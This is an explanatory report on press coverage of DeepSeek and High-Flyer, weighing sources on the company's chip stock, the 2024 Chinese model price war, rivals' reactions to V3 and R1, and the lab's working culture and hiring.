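# LatePost's reporting on DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng and High-Flyer

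## LatePost, High-Flyer and the chips behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It builds large language models, publishes them for anyone to run, and sells access to them cheaply. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money, staff and computers from High-Flyer (幻方), a hedge fund he co-founded in 2015 that uses computer models to pick its trades. Liang rarely speaks in public, so much of what outsiders know about the company comes from a few Chinese journalists, some of whom work for the business news outlet LatePost (晚点LatePost).

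LatePost publishes mainly on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Its chief editor, Huang Junjie, described the outlet in an undated Telum Media interview, *Telum Talks To... Huang Junjie, Chief Editor / Partner, LatePost*. The magazine *Caijing* holds a minority stake. At the time of the interview, the newsroom had 14 reporters and editors and was expanding its coverage from China's big technology companies to other industries. Huang thinks most WeChat readers reach stories through links shared by friends.

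LatePost's company reporting often relies on unnamed insiders, as in its long profile of DeepSeek from April 2026. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an English summary that matches the profile but does not name LatePost, ends with a quotation from "a person close to DeepSeek". People outside the newsroom cannot check such sources and can only compare the claims with other records.

Four DeepSeek models come up again and again in this coverage:

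- V2, from May 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model: only part of the network runs for each token, the small piece of text by which model use is measured and priced. Its low price set off a price war in China.
- V3, from December 2024, is a general-purpose model that did well at mathematics, code and Chinese.
- R1, from 20 January 2025, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek published its weights, the trained parameters that others need to run it.
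- V4 followed in spring 2026. The news site DoNews, on its topic page *梁文锋*, has DeepSeek extending a discount on the V4-Pro version by 29 April and promising a further cut once Huawei's Ascend 950 chips arrived.

Yu Lili (于丽丽) wrote the two well-known interviews with Liang for Waves (暗涌Waves), a publication of the media company 36Kr, not for LatePost. Their source is easy to mistake. A January 2025 Bloomberg profile of Liang, republished by TechCentral, attributes a line from the later interview simply to 36Kr. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated that interview in *Deepseek*, which introduces it as the work of "a 36Kr sub-brand".

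The interviews also cover different topics. 于 (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, spoke to Liang in May 2023, when DeepSeek had been named but had no model. They discussed chips, money and hiring, and Liang was still gauging interest from outside funders. By July 2024, V2 was on the market, and Waves asked about pricing, model design and why DeepSeek gives its work away. Liang now had no short-term plan to raise money, and he said the obstacle was "bans on shipments of advanced chips". The 2023 interview is the more useful source on High-Flyer's hardware.

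### From hedge fund to AI lab

Most of High-Flyer's history comes from Bloomberg and Waves, and LatePost's profile adds only a little. According to the Bloomberg profile in TechCentral, Liang and two university classmates began trading Chinese shares in 2008. They tried several approaches before settling on systematic trading in 2015, the year they set up the fund. Their first model used prices and trading volumes. In 2016 they tried machine learning, which the fund's chief executive, Simon Lu, later credited with finding new factors (measurable traits that help predict a share's return) and non-linear links between them. By 2018 machine learning was part of the fund's products. According to the fund's own 2020 sales brochure, its flagship product beat its index, the CSI 500, by a combined 120 percentage points over three years.

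Liang told Yu that High-Flyer went from a single GPU, the type of processor used to train AI models, to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. High-Flyer kept the early ones in a commercial data centre, but built its own server room when it had more than a few hundred and the data centre could no longer meet its needs. Its first large cluster, Firefly I, cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 GPUs. Firefly II, two years later, cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 Nvidia A100s.

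Liang said High-Flyer bought so many chips out of curiosity about how far AI could go, and that trading alone would have needed only a few. He also said the need for computing power became clear with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, yet most people still could not see the point of it in 2021, when High-Flyer was investing in Firefly II. He gave this account after ChatGPT had made the purchase look wise, and nobody else in the interview confirms his motive.

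High-Flyer ran into trouble in the same year that it bought the big cluster. Bloomberg puts its assets at more than 90 billion yuan in 2021, and Xinmin Weekly (2025) reports that they were briefly above 100 billion that August. Then some of its funds suffered record falls, and in December 2021 High-Flyer apologised to investors. "We feel deeply guilty," it wrote, explaining that its AI had mistimed trades and coped badly with large market swings. It closed to new money and said it would shrink. Three months later its marketing head advised clients who disliked volatility to take their money out. In 2024 High-Flyer said it would wind down the products that bet on both rising and falling prices, and by January 2025 it managed around 60 billion yuan. Liang only touched on these troubles with Yu in 2023, when he said that the fund no longer raised much money from the public.

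High-Flyer announced its move into large models on 11 April 2023, quoting a line it attributed to the film director François Truffaut about being insanely ambitious and insanely sincere. In May it named the new organisation DeepSeek. Hiring had begun at the end of 2022, after ChatGPT became popular, and High-Flyer lent some of its own staff to fill the gaps and paid for the research. DoNews reported that by April 2026 DeepSeek had a registered capital of 15 million yuan, and that Liang held 34% of the company and controlled 84.3%.

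LatePost's profile adds detail to an episode that Waves had only partly covered. In 2023 Liang complained to Yu that venture capital firms wanted a quick exit and would not pay for research. According to LabIndex, he had asked for an unusual cap on investors' returns, and no institution invested. The two accounts are consistent, which makes each more believable. The profile also reports that by 2026 DeepSeek was larger than its parent, High-Flyer, and was the largest organisation Liang had ever run.

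### The leaked investor meeting

The most recent figure for DeepSeek's chips needs some care because it comes from a purported transcript. On 20 May 2026, Liang spoke online for nearly four hours to investors in the company's first outside funding round. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* says a PDF "claiming to be the transcript" began to circulate in July.

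The business site Huxiu (虎嗅) published the text with a warning that names and numbers might be wrong. According to 虎嗅网's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), software had transcribed the speech and an AI had tidied the transcript. The PDF did not separate the speakers, neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and Huxiu had not heard the recording.

The full transcript on the finance site Gelonghui has speaker labels, which somebody must have added afterwards, and blanks out the name of a rival, Zhipu, that Huxiu prints. In one copy Liang compares his restraint on prices to open-sourcing, and in the other to *not* open-sourcing. Elsewhere he gives the size of a future model as "150B, 156B, or 255", meaning billions of parameters in use at once, but an investor later in the meeting takes the range to be 150 to 250 billion. Liang also calls TileLang, a programming language for AI chips, DeepSeek's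 own technology, while LabIndex credits it to Peking University.

Still, the meeting happened and the text seems broadly genuine. Li Lei and Wen Menghua of National Business Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, took the text to an institution that had invested in DeepSeek. The institution confirmed that the meeting took place in May and called the contents true and credible (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). DeepSeek had not answered the reporters' questions, and Feng (2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, found no official confirmation either. But the *Post* had reported in June, a month before the leak, that Liang had pressed his long-term vision on investors in May (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). DeepSeek also suspended its second funding round after the remarks spread, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses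 fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, though this is weaker evidence because a damaging forgery might have had the same effect.

The institution vouched for the document as a whole, which is weaker than vouching for any one number in it. 李 and 温's digest of Liang's remarks on the computing gap leaves out the chip count. That may be deliberate, since in the transcript the host asks the investors not to pass figures on and specifically mentions the number of cards.

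### How many chips?

Four figures circulate, and people often quote them against each other as though they measured the same thing.

| Figure | Date | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 A100s | 2021 | High-Flyer, through 于 | Chips in one cluster the fund built |
| $5.576 million | December 2024 | DeepSeek, through Xinmin Weekly | Stated cost of training V3 |
| Upwards of 50,000 Hopper chips | Late 2024 | The analyst Dylan Patel, through ChinaTalk | Chips he guessed DeepSeek had |
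| About 20,000 H-equivalents | May 2026 | Liang, in the transcript at Gelonghui | Chips DeepSeek had at the time |

The figure of 10,000 A100s is the best supported of these. High-Flyer bought the chips before the United States banned their export to China, so it had no reason to hide them. The price is also believable, since 1 billion yuan for 10,000 chips comes to about $15,000 each at the exchange rate of the time, including servers and cabling. 于 cites one outside check, a count by the Chinese outlet Caijing Eleven that found at most five companies in China with more than 10,000 GPUs, including High-Flyer. Bloomberg and ChinaTalk repeat the number, but they probably rely on the same public statements and so add little support.

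The $5.576 million figure for V3 comes from the technical report that DeepSeek published with the model. It is about 40 million yuan, a twenty-fifth of what Firefly II cost, and makes sense only as the price of computing time for training, not of the machines themselves. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, $5.576 million buys about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 2,000 chips would deliver in two months. A lab that owned 10,000 chips, or 50,000, could have reported the same sum.

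The cost of training a finished model also excludes the work that leads up to it. Liang told Yu in 2023 that copying a known model takes a few training runs and costs little, whereas research needs "all kinds of experiments and comparisons" and so far more computing power. V3's stated cost leaves out the experiments, salaries and cluster that are part of the cost of building a lab like DeepSeek.

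ChinaTalk labels Patel's figure of 50,000 as his "best guess", and accounts of it differ. In ChinaTalk's version, DeepSeek *has* upwards of 50,000 Hopper GPUs, while in the Bloomberg profile that TechCentral carried, Patel speculates that DeepSeek *needs* at least 50,000 H100s. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that followed the A100. It includes the H100 and slower versions that Nvidia made for China under the export rules. One of those, the H20, does roughly a seventh of the H100's training arithmetic per second, so 50,000 Hoppers could be a huge stock of computing power or a fairly modest one, depending on the mix.

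Summaries of the transcript disagree about whether the 20,000 H-equivalents Liang mentions belong to DeepSeek or to China as a whole. An H-equivalent is a way of counting mixed chips as the number of Hopper chips with the same total computing power. The description attached to Huxiu's page attributes the 20,000 to China, while the summary at the top of the same page attributes them to DeepSeek. The confusion arises because Liang has just asked how "we" differ from the United States. In the Gelonghui text, however, "we" almost certainly means DeepSeek. Liang says that "we" have about 20,000 H-equivalents, that most arrived in the past month or two, and that many machines have yet to come. He expects more large batches in the coming months, nearly all from Nvidia, and then discusses how fast "we" might spend the money from the funding round. The deliveries and the funding round both point to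 a company rather than a country. A national total of 20,000 would also conflict with his later remark that the big Chinese internet companies are getting well over 100,000 Huawei cards. Liang gives the number twice in a few sentences, so a transcription software error is less likely here than elsewhere.

If most of the 20,000 had just arrived, DeepSeek was running on fewer than 10,000 H-equivalents at the start of 2026. Liang also says the company had rather little computing power in 2025. The 10,000 old A100s are consistent with that estimate, because an H100 does about three times the training arithmetic of an A100, which makes them equal to a little over 3,000 H-equivalents. V3's cost is also consistent with the estimate if about 2,000 chips were enough for the run.

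Patel's figure does not fit, and the dates make the mismatch worse, since his guess is both older and larger than Liang's figure. Renting is unlikely to explain the gap, because Liang says in the transcript that DeepSeek built all of its clusters itself. Patel may have counted many slow chips, or chips that High-Flyer held and DeepSeek could borrow, or he may have guessed too high. Liang had a reason to dwell on scarcity, since he was talking to investors whose money he wanted to spend on chips. In the transcript he also says that DeepSeek can buy some "non-compliant" (不合规) cards. He does not say which rules he means, and one word in a machine transcript is weak evidence, but a company that bought such cards would be unlikely to publish an exact inventory. On balance, the lower figure seems closer to the truth, because Liang is best placed to know and, apart from wanting to explain what the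 money was for, had no evident reason to make DeepSeek look weaker than it was to people buying a share of it.

The May count probably excludes Huawei's chips, since Liang dates the large Ascend 950 systems to the second half of 2026. He expects about 16,000 of the 950s, which he estimates are equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series chips, and he wants them mostly to help Huawei improve its software. Even with everything on order, he thinks DeepSeek can only keep experimenting at its present scale, with tens of billions of parameters active at a time. To train a model as big as the largest abroad, which he puts at about 800 billion, he would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting the chips needed for research.

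## The 2024 price cuts and the reaction to V3 and R1

DeepSeek had far fewer chips than China's internet giants, so it had a lot to gain from designs that got more work out of each one. V2 was its first model to make those gains obvious to customers. From 6 May 2024, DeepSeek charged developers 1 yuan per million tokens they sent to V2 and 2 yuan per million tokens it generated. Baidu, the Chinese search company, was charging 120 yuan per million tokens for its Wenxin 4.0 model at the time, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*, a translated 36Kr article. By 22 May, most of China's large AI companies had cut at least some of their prices.

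The familiar accounts of this price war come from the business outlets 36Kr, Wallstreetcn and Yicai, not from LatePost. LatePost contributed later, with a report on the position of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, after R1.

### Why V2 was cheap to run

V2 was cheap mainly because of two design choices, which DeepSeek described in its 2024 paper on the model. The first was its version of mixture of experts. V2 divides much of each layer into small sub-networks called experts. A router chooses 6 out of 160 for each token, and two more always run. V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses only about 21 billion of them at a time, so it does roughly a tenth of the arithmetic it would need if they all ran. *Igniting a price war in the Chinese large-scale model market* (Zhao, 2024) reports that Andrew Carr, chief scientist at the animation start-up Cartwheel, thought DeepSeek had taken the idea to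 an extreme. The drawback is that all 236 billion parameters have to stay in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts, so the design saves the most money when many customers share the same machines.

The other choice reduced the memory needed for attention, the step in which a model uses earlier text. To avoid repeating work, a model normally stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each of its attention "heads". This store grows with the length of the text and limits how many customers one chip can serve at once. V2 has 128 heads, and each key and value has 128 numbers, so the standard method would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V2 instead stores a compressed version of 576 numbers. DeepSeek reported that V2's store took 93.3% less memory than that of its previous large model, which already stored less than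 the standard method. The saving came partly from using fewer bits for each number. DeepSeek also reported that V2 could produce text up to 5.76 times as fast as the previous model.

These numbers can also be used to check roughly whether V2's price covered its costs. DeepSeek said that a server with eight Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, could generate more than 50,000 tokens a second. That is 180 million an hour, which at 2 yuan per million brings in 360 yuan, or about $50. KrASIA gives peak revenue of $35.4 per server per hour and a gross margin above 70%, but $35 is 70% of $50, so its figure is probably profit, not revenue. Liang told Waves that he set the price slightly above cost. A 70% margin is much more than "slightly", but it assumes a server that is busy all day and leaves out salaries and research. Both claims can be true if DeepSeek's servers often sat idle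 or if Liang was counting more of his costs.

### Who moved first

KrASIA gives the order of the main cuts, and the dates leave little doubt that DeepSeek went first.

| Date in May 2024 | Company and model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | DeepSeek, V2 | 1 yuan for input, 2 yuan for output |
| 11 | Zhipu, GLM-3-Turbo | Cut from 5 yuan to 1 yuan |
| 15 | ByteDance, Doubao | 0.8 yuan |
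| 21 | Alibaba, Qwen-Long | Cut from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan |
| 21, four hours later | Baidu, Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | Free |

Alibaba announced a cut from 0.02 to 0.0005 yuan per thousand tokens, or from 20 to 0.5 yuan per million. This was a fall of 97.5%, which news reports gave as 97%. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (2024) reports that two more companies followed Alibaba. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, made its lightest model free and cut the prices of two larger ones by 50–70%, and the speech-technology company iFlytek made its light model free.

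ByteDance's price is less certain. Lv (2024), in *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector*, puts it at 0.0008 Chinese cents per thousand tokens, a hundredth of the figure in the table, but "cents" must be a slip for yuan. Lv also says the price was 99.3% below the industry average, and Wallstreetcn gives the same percentage for the gap with an Alibaba model that cost 0.12 yuan per thousand tokens. That works out at about 0.0008 yuan per thousand, or 0.8 yuan per million. Zhao gives a different price, 0.6 yuan per million output tokens. Output normally costs more than input, so 0.8 and 0.6 yuan are unlikely to be the input and output prices of one model. ByteDance launched nine models that day, and the 0.6 yuan price probably belongs to a smaller one. If 0.8 yuan was the main model's input price, as seems likely, ByteDance charged a fifth less than V2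 for input, but these figures don't show which was cheaper for output.

### Did V2 cause the cuts?

Lv's headline, from the day after ByteDance's launch, credits ByteDance with starting the price war, but most later accounts credit DeepSeek. The dates show only that V2 came first, and the big companies might have cut their prices soon anyway.

Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance had good reasons to cut prices. All four rent out computers through cloud businesses, and a cheap model can bring in customers who then pay for storage and other services. Wallstreetcn points out that Alibaba Cloud's revenue had grown by only 3% over the year, to 25.6 billion yuan in the quarter, and that sales outside the Alibaba group had been falling for several quarters. Alibaba had promised investors a return to double-digit growth. Tan Dai, the head of ByteDance's cloud business, argued that low prices would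 persuade companies to experiment, because a failed trial would cost them 8,000 yuan instead of 800,000. Prices were also falling abroad, where OpenAI had made four rounds of cuts since the start of 2023. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) treats rock-bottom prices as a habitual tactic of China's biggest companies.

The choice of models also suggests that the companies wanted new customers more than to match V2. Baidu gave away two lighter models, but not Wenxin 4.0, which had cost 120 yuan. iFlytek charged 0.21 yuan per ten thousand tokens for its best model, or 21 yuan per million, still 21 times V2's input price. Some companies without a big cloud business to win customers for saw less reason to cut prices. Lee Kai-Fu, who runs the start-up 01.AI, said on 21 May that he would keep charging 20 yuan.

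The evidence that DeepSeek's V2 prompted the price cuts is mostly their timing. 36Kr's article contrasts the sudden cuts of May 2024 with those of 2023, which had followed gradual improvements in efficiency. Slow growth at Alibaba Cloud explains why Alibaba wanted customers, but growth had been slow for several quarters, so it does not explain why Alibaba cut prices that month.

Something similar happened two years later. When V4 came out in April 2026, Chinese developers had been raising prices and withdrawing subscriptions with unlimited use, according to Fortune (2026). Chang reports in *DeepSeek V4 forces rivals to slash prices, rattling China’s cloud providers* that V4 then led developers, including the phone and car maker Xiaomi, to cut their API prices. The cloud companies had also been competing while prices rose, so their rivalry alone doesn't explain the reversal well. This makes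 it more likely that DeepSeek's prices had mattered in 2024 too.

In Liang's account, both explanations played a part. He told Waves that he had not expected the reaction or realised how sensitive people would be about price. DeepSeek, he said, had worked out its costs and priced accordingly. He gave little weight to Zhipu's cut because it applied to an entry-level model, and said ByteDance was the first company that really followed, by lowering the price of its main model to DeepSeek's level. He thought this prompted the others to cut their prices. He had assumed that the large tech companies' costs were much higher than DeepSeek's and that none of them would sell at a loss.

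Outsiders cannot check whether Liang expected a price war, and he had an interest in looking like an engineer who had stumbled into one. But his order of events fits the dates. Alibaba cut its prices 15 days after V2 and only six days after ByteDance, to just below ByteDance's level. Baidu responded to Alibaba within four hours. V2 probably set the timing and showed how low prices could go, while competition for cloud customers explains why the cuts spread so fast and why some companies cut their prices to zero.

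### After V3 and R1

V3, released in December 2024, kept both of V2's cost-saving designs and took one of them further. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2025), it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or about 5.5%, compared with 9% for V2. Its stated training cost of $5.6 million impressed specialists, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy called it a "joke of a budget". Alarm spread more widely after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model triggered a sell-off in American technology shares, which at one point had lost $1 trillion in value, according to Fortune.

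Chinese rivals made several announcements around then, but some came too early to be a response to R1. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, published the weights of its MiniMax-01 models on 15 January (MiniMax, 2025), five days before R1. It had not opened its models before, so V3 or V2 might have influenced the decision. KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025) quotes MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, as saying that if he could start again he would have gone open source "on day one", but does not name the original interview. DeepSeek had less influence on the models' design, since MiniMax had put more than 80% of its computing power into mixture-of-experts models in 2023 and released one in early 2024, before V2.

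Zheng (2025) reports in *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1* that Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, launched its K1.5 model just over an hour after R1. Moonshot may have hurried the announcement, but an hour is too short to train a model, so K1.5 was already finished when R1 came out. Both companies were probably trying to match OpenAI's o1, which had come out the previous September.

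Alibaba's release is easier to connect with DeepSeek. On the evening of 28 January, the eve of the Lunar New Year, Alibaba released a new version of Qwen and said the model surpassed V3, according to DW's *阿里云推出AI旗舰模型 称超越DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Few companies would launch a model that evening without some pressure to hurry. The comparison was Alibaba's own, though, and did not include the newer R1.

The strongest evidence that rivals responded is that they began to offer DeepSeek's models themselves. *Tencent, ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Embrace DeepSeek* (Chen and Zheng, 2025) reports that both Tencent and ByteDance had put the models on their cloud platforms by 5 February, which any customer could check by logging in. Tencent let customers set up the models with one click and try some of them free. Because DeepSeek had published the weights, Tencent and ByteDance could run the models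 on their own machines and charge for the computing time. DeepSeek's models could bring customers to their clouds, just as their own cheap models had in 2024.

Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development*, an undated English summary of a report it credits to LatePost, describes two sources of pressure on ByteDance. One was DeepSeek, which had built impressive models with fewer than 200 people. The other was Tencent, which had gained more AI users than expected after adding DeepSeek to its products. ByteDance had almost 2,500 people in its AI organisation and planned to spend at least 90 billion yuan on computing power in 2025, about 90 times what High-Flyer had paid for Firefly II.

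ByteDance's heavy spending began before R1 and was not simply a reaction to it. According to the same summary, ByteDance ordered more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in the first half of 2023, before DeepSeek had a model, and had secured over 100,000 GPUs by the end of that year or earlier. The summary does not show how much of the 2025 budget, if any, came after R1. ByteDance is a private company and does not publish accounts that would show whether it spent the money.

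The staff changes are better documented. According to Pandaily's version of LatePost's report, Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher from Google, was helping to lead Seed, the division that builds ByteDance's models. South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure* confirms the hire, citing employees, and adds that Wu reported directly to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, rather than to the existing head of Seed. Pandaily gives the date as February 2024, but the *Post* covered it as news in February 2025. The mistake could be LatePost's or the translator's. Citing LatePost, Wang (2026) notes in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* that ByteDance later recruited from DeepSeek as well.

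Liang Rubo's remarks at an all-staff meeting on 13 February 2025 are good evidence for the claim that ByteDance felt under pressure. According to Yicai's *ByteDance’s Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage*, he said that ByteDance had been slower than the start-ups to take up large language models, and had begun discussing models such as GPT in its regular technical reviews only in 2023. The Korea Times (2025), carrying a *South China Morning Post* story that credits the Chinese outlet The Paper, adds that he thought ByteDance had noticed the change of direction after o1 but followed it up too slowly. He also told staff that DeepSeek had not invented the step-by-step reasoning used in R1, so he took R1 as proof that ByteDance had been late to a technique it already knew about.

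Moonshot's response is harder to interpret. Pandaily's *Under DeepSeek’s Impact, Moonshot AI Significantly Reduces Marketing Budget*, which credits Jiemian, reports that the company sharply reduced its marketing budget in February and paused advertising on several Android channels. Internally, Moonshot blamed "external factors" and a change of strategy. Zhang (2025) heard from unnamed sources that the excitement over DeepSeek was bringing Kimi new users anyway, so it needed less advertising. The second explanation is more flattering to Moonshot, but neither is supported by user numbers.

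Other start-ups were cutting back too. Zhang reports that, of the six best-known Chinese model start-ups, only StepFun had not reduced or paused its advertising, so Zhipu and MiniMax were among those that had. In March, Caixin's *DeepSeek Sets Up Race for Chinese Dominance in AI* (2025) described a general shift from winning users to improving the technology. R1 probably sped this up, but doubts about buying users were older. In remarks that KrASIA published in January, Yan had already complained that Chinese AI companies were spending enormous sums on users because they wrongly believed that more users would make their models improve faster.

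## How the lab works and whom it hires

LatePost's fullest account of life inside DeepSeek is its April 2026 profile, published a few weeks before V4. LabIndex's English summary names no reporters, and it quotes a person close to DeepSeek and "another observer", both unnamed. LabIndex's page on DeepSeek credits the article to LatePost and dates it 28 March, while Trivium China's *DeepSeek runs a radically different AI lab* (2026) dates it 1 April. The April date is more likely because Trivium was writing only two days later, but only LatePost's original could settle it.

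### Hours and structure

According to LabIndex, most employees leave the office between 6 and 7 pm on weekdays. Nobody clocks in, and DeepSeek has no explicit performance reviews or deadlines. It pays for sports courses and gym visits after work. Liang thinks that a person can do high-quality work for at most six to eight hours a day, and that tired people make decisions that waste chips.

If such a careless setting spoiled one week of a training run like V3's, on about 2,000 chips, DeepSeek would lose 336,000 chip-hours, worth about $670,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The run would also have used at least a fifth of the computing power that Liang's figures imply for the start of 2026. A few extra hours of an engineer's work in the evening are worth far less. The argument assumes that tiredness causes mistakes of this size, and LabIndex gives no example of one.

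The research team has just over 100 people and only two levels, Liang and everyone else. DeepSeek has no second-in-command. Most of the researchers were born around 2000 and call Liang, who was born in 1985, "Boss Liang" (梁老板), though LabIndex compares him to an academic adviser. There are three groups of a few dozen people each, one for base model design, one for infrastructure and one for data. The borders between them are loose. Liang goes to every team's meetings, and most weekly meetings are open to people from other teams.

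With only two levels, Liang can't be supervising everybody closely. Half an hour a week with each of 100 researchers would take 50 hours, more than the 30 to 40 hours of good work his own rule allows. Some researchers are probably guiding others informally, and much of the remaining guidance must come from the open meetings.

### Other accounts of the lab

The best outside check comes from Chi Yu (池羽), who joined as a research intern in July 2023, during the first year of a doctorate, and stayed for a year. Chi's field was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and nobody at DeepSeek was working on it yet. In China Newsweek's *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价* (2026), Chi recalls Liang saying, "You teach me reinforcement learning." Chi worked alone on the first version of the reinforcement learning software, and Liang then assigned more researchers to the project. At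 weekly meetings Liang kept pressing people on the technical details he thought important, but he let them try their own approach first on unfamiliar subjects.

Chi's account fits the profile's picture of Liang as an academic adviser, and Chi is a named source describing his own work. But he left almost two years before the profile appeared, when DeepSeek was smaller and, as he remembers it, each person had a lot of computing power. He also says more about freedom and management than about working hours.

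*这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026) recounts that Liang described a similar way of working to Waves in 2024. He said that DeepSeek did not usually divide up the work in advance. Researchers who ran into a problem would pull in colleagues to discuss it, and if an idea looked promising, the company would move resources to it from the top. V2's compressed attention store began as one young researcher's personal interest, and a team then spent several months getting it to work. Chi's project developed in the same way. These two specific cases, told by different people, are better evidence than general statements about freedom.

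The investor-meeting transcript, which one investing institution vouched for as a whole, has Liang saying much the same in May 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he described two lines of management, one top-down and one bottom-up, and said DeepSeek had no KPIs, or numerical performance targets. He hoped formal assignments would take up no more than half of anyone's time, and people could do what they liked with the rest. He said his authority rested on consensus and that he did not decide everything himself.

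In the same remarks Liang said that staff generally did not work much overtime, because research needs a relaxed environment and a company that concentrates on a few things has less to do. The profile gives a different reason, that tired people make decisions that waste chips, so neither text looks like a copy of the other. Liang may still be the original source of both, since employees who talk to reporters often repeat what their boss has told them. Investors would probably have preferred to hear about long hours, which makes Liang's remark a little more believable, but he was also presenting a stable and contented team as one of DeepSeek's strengths.

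English-language coverage adds little independent support. Fortune (2026) carried Liang's remarks on overtime and KPIs, as did The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s founder says his workers have no KPIs and no overtime*, which relies on a transcript that Tencent Technology obtained. The Next Web overstated the remarks, changing "not much overtime" to "no overtime" and presenting Liang's hope about half of people's time as a fact about their working day. It also describes Liang as addressing staff, while Tencent Technology's own edition of the remarks (腾讯科技, *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*) describes a meeting with investors. Burleigh's older profile, *DeepSeek’s CEO came out of nowhere to challenge Jensen Huang* (2025), presents Liang as humble and nerdy. Chi also remembers him as modest, but neither description has much to do with working hours.

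Repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. In *DeepSeek无人创业*, a November article for the investment news site PEdaily, 冯雨晨 (2026) wrote that DeepSeek had roughly two levels in research and no clocking in. The article also gives Liang's limit of six to eight hours and his point about wasted computing power, without naming a source. The passage matches the profile so closely that it probably comes from LatePost, directly or through someone else.

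### Is DeepSeek the only lab that does not overwork?

LabIndex describes DeepSeek as the only core AI lab in the world that does not overwork its people. It says engineers at Google, OpenAI, xAI and ByteDance work 70 to 80 hours a week. China's "996" schedule, from 9 am to 9 pm six days a week, comes to 72 hours. If DeepSeek's staff arrive between 9 and 10 am, leave between 6 and 7 pm and don't work at weekends, they spend 40 to 50 hours a week at the office, including meals.

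That is a large difference, but the evidence for it is one-sided, because LabIndex gives no source for the hours at the other four companies. Google alone has thousands of people working on AI, and they are unlikely to all keep the same hours. The list also leaves out Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and many smaller labs, and the claim would be false if any one of them kept ordinary hours. The Next Web reports that Western venture capitalists are promoting 996, but this does not show how long people at any particular lab work.

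*The Lights Never Dim* (2026) describes a floor of DeepSeek's Beijing office lit up at 2 am, with rows of young engineers at work, and a company on a "war footing". It attributes this to unspecified "reports", so it is weak evidence of late nights. The description could also be partly true without contradicting the profile, since LatePost's claim is about *most* employees, and people who don't have to clock in can start late.

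A better reason for doubt comes from one of the company's own team leaders. Cui Tianyi (崔添翼), who joined in March 2026, leads a new team that builds the "harness", the software through which a model uses tools and carries out tasks. In June he said the team had a heavy workload and far too few people, according to Yicai. Most researchers may well keep ordinary hours, as several accounts suggest, but some engineering teams may not. The claim that no other leading lab keeps ordinary hours remains unproven.

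### The count of 172 researchers

LabIndex reports that before 2025 DeepSeek almost never hired experienced people, preferring new graduates and interns whom it could take on permanently. In February 2025, Xinmin Weekly described an unwritten rule that DeepSeek rejected applicants with more than eight years' experience and required those with more than five to be exceptional. The magazine gives no source for the rule, but Liang had told Waves that his team consisted of new graduates, doctoral students on internships and people a few years out of university.

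The profile supports this with a count of 172 researchers who worked on three generations of models: DeepSeek LLM, V2, and V3 with R1. More than 70% had only a bachelor's or master's degree, and more than 70% were under 30, so at least 40% were both under 30 and without a doctorate. LabIndex does not identify who made the count or how they found people's ages and degrees. The names probably came from DeepSeek's papers, which credit contributors but do not give their ages, so whoever made the count must have looked those up elsewhere or estimated them from graduation dates.

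The share without a doctorate is also less striking than it looks, because some of the 70% were close to finishing one and may have done so since. Liang said his staff included doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, who still have only a bachelor's or master's degree.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a Stanford study, gives a larger and better-explained count. It covers the 223 people listed as authors on five DeepSeek papers and uses records of their publications, citations and institutions, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had some experience in the United States, and most of those had gone back to China.

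Liang told Waves that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. The difference may partly be because he was talking about one model, while the Stanford study covered five papers and may have counted short stays abroad. But a quarter is a large share, so the common description of DeepSeek's researchers as almost entirely trained in China seems exaggerated.

The Hoover Institution (2026) extended the study to seven papers, including V4's, which raised the number of authors to 356. As a group, they were more highly cited and better qualified than a year earlier. Some of that would have happened without any change in hiring, because students finish their degrees and a famous paper brings citations to everyone credited on it. So the result does not show that DeepSeek had begun to hire more senior people.

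Author lists can also show continuity in staff. Zegart and Johnston found 31 people on all five of the papers they studied, or about one author in seven. The rest had not necessarily left, because anyone who joined after the first paper could not appear on all five. The V3 report uses an asterisk to mark the names of people who had left by the time it came out.

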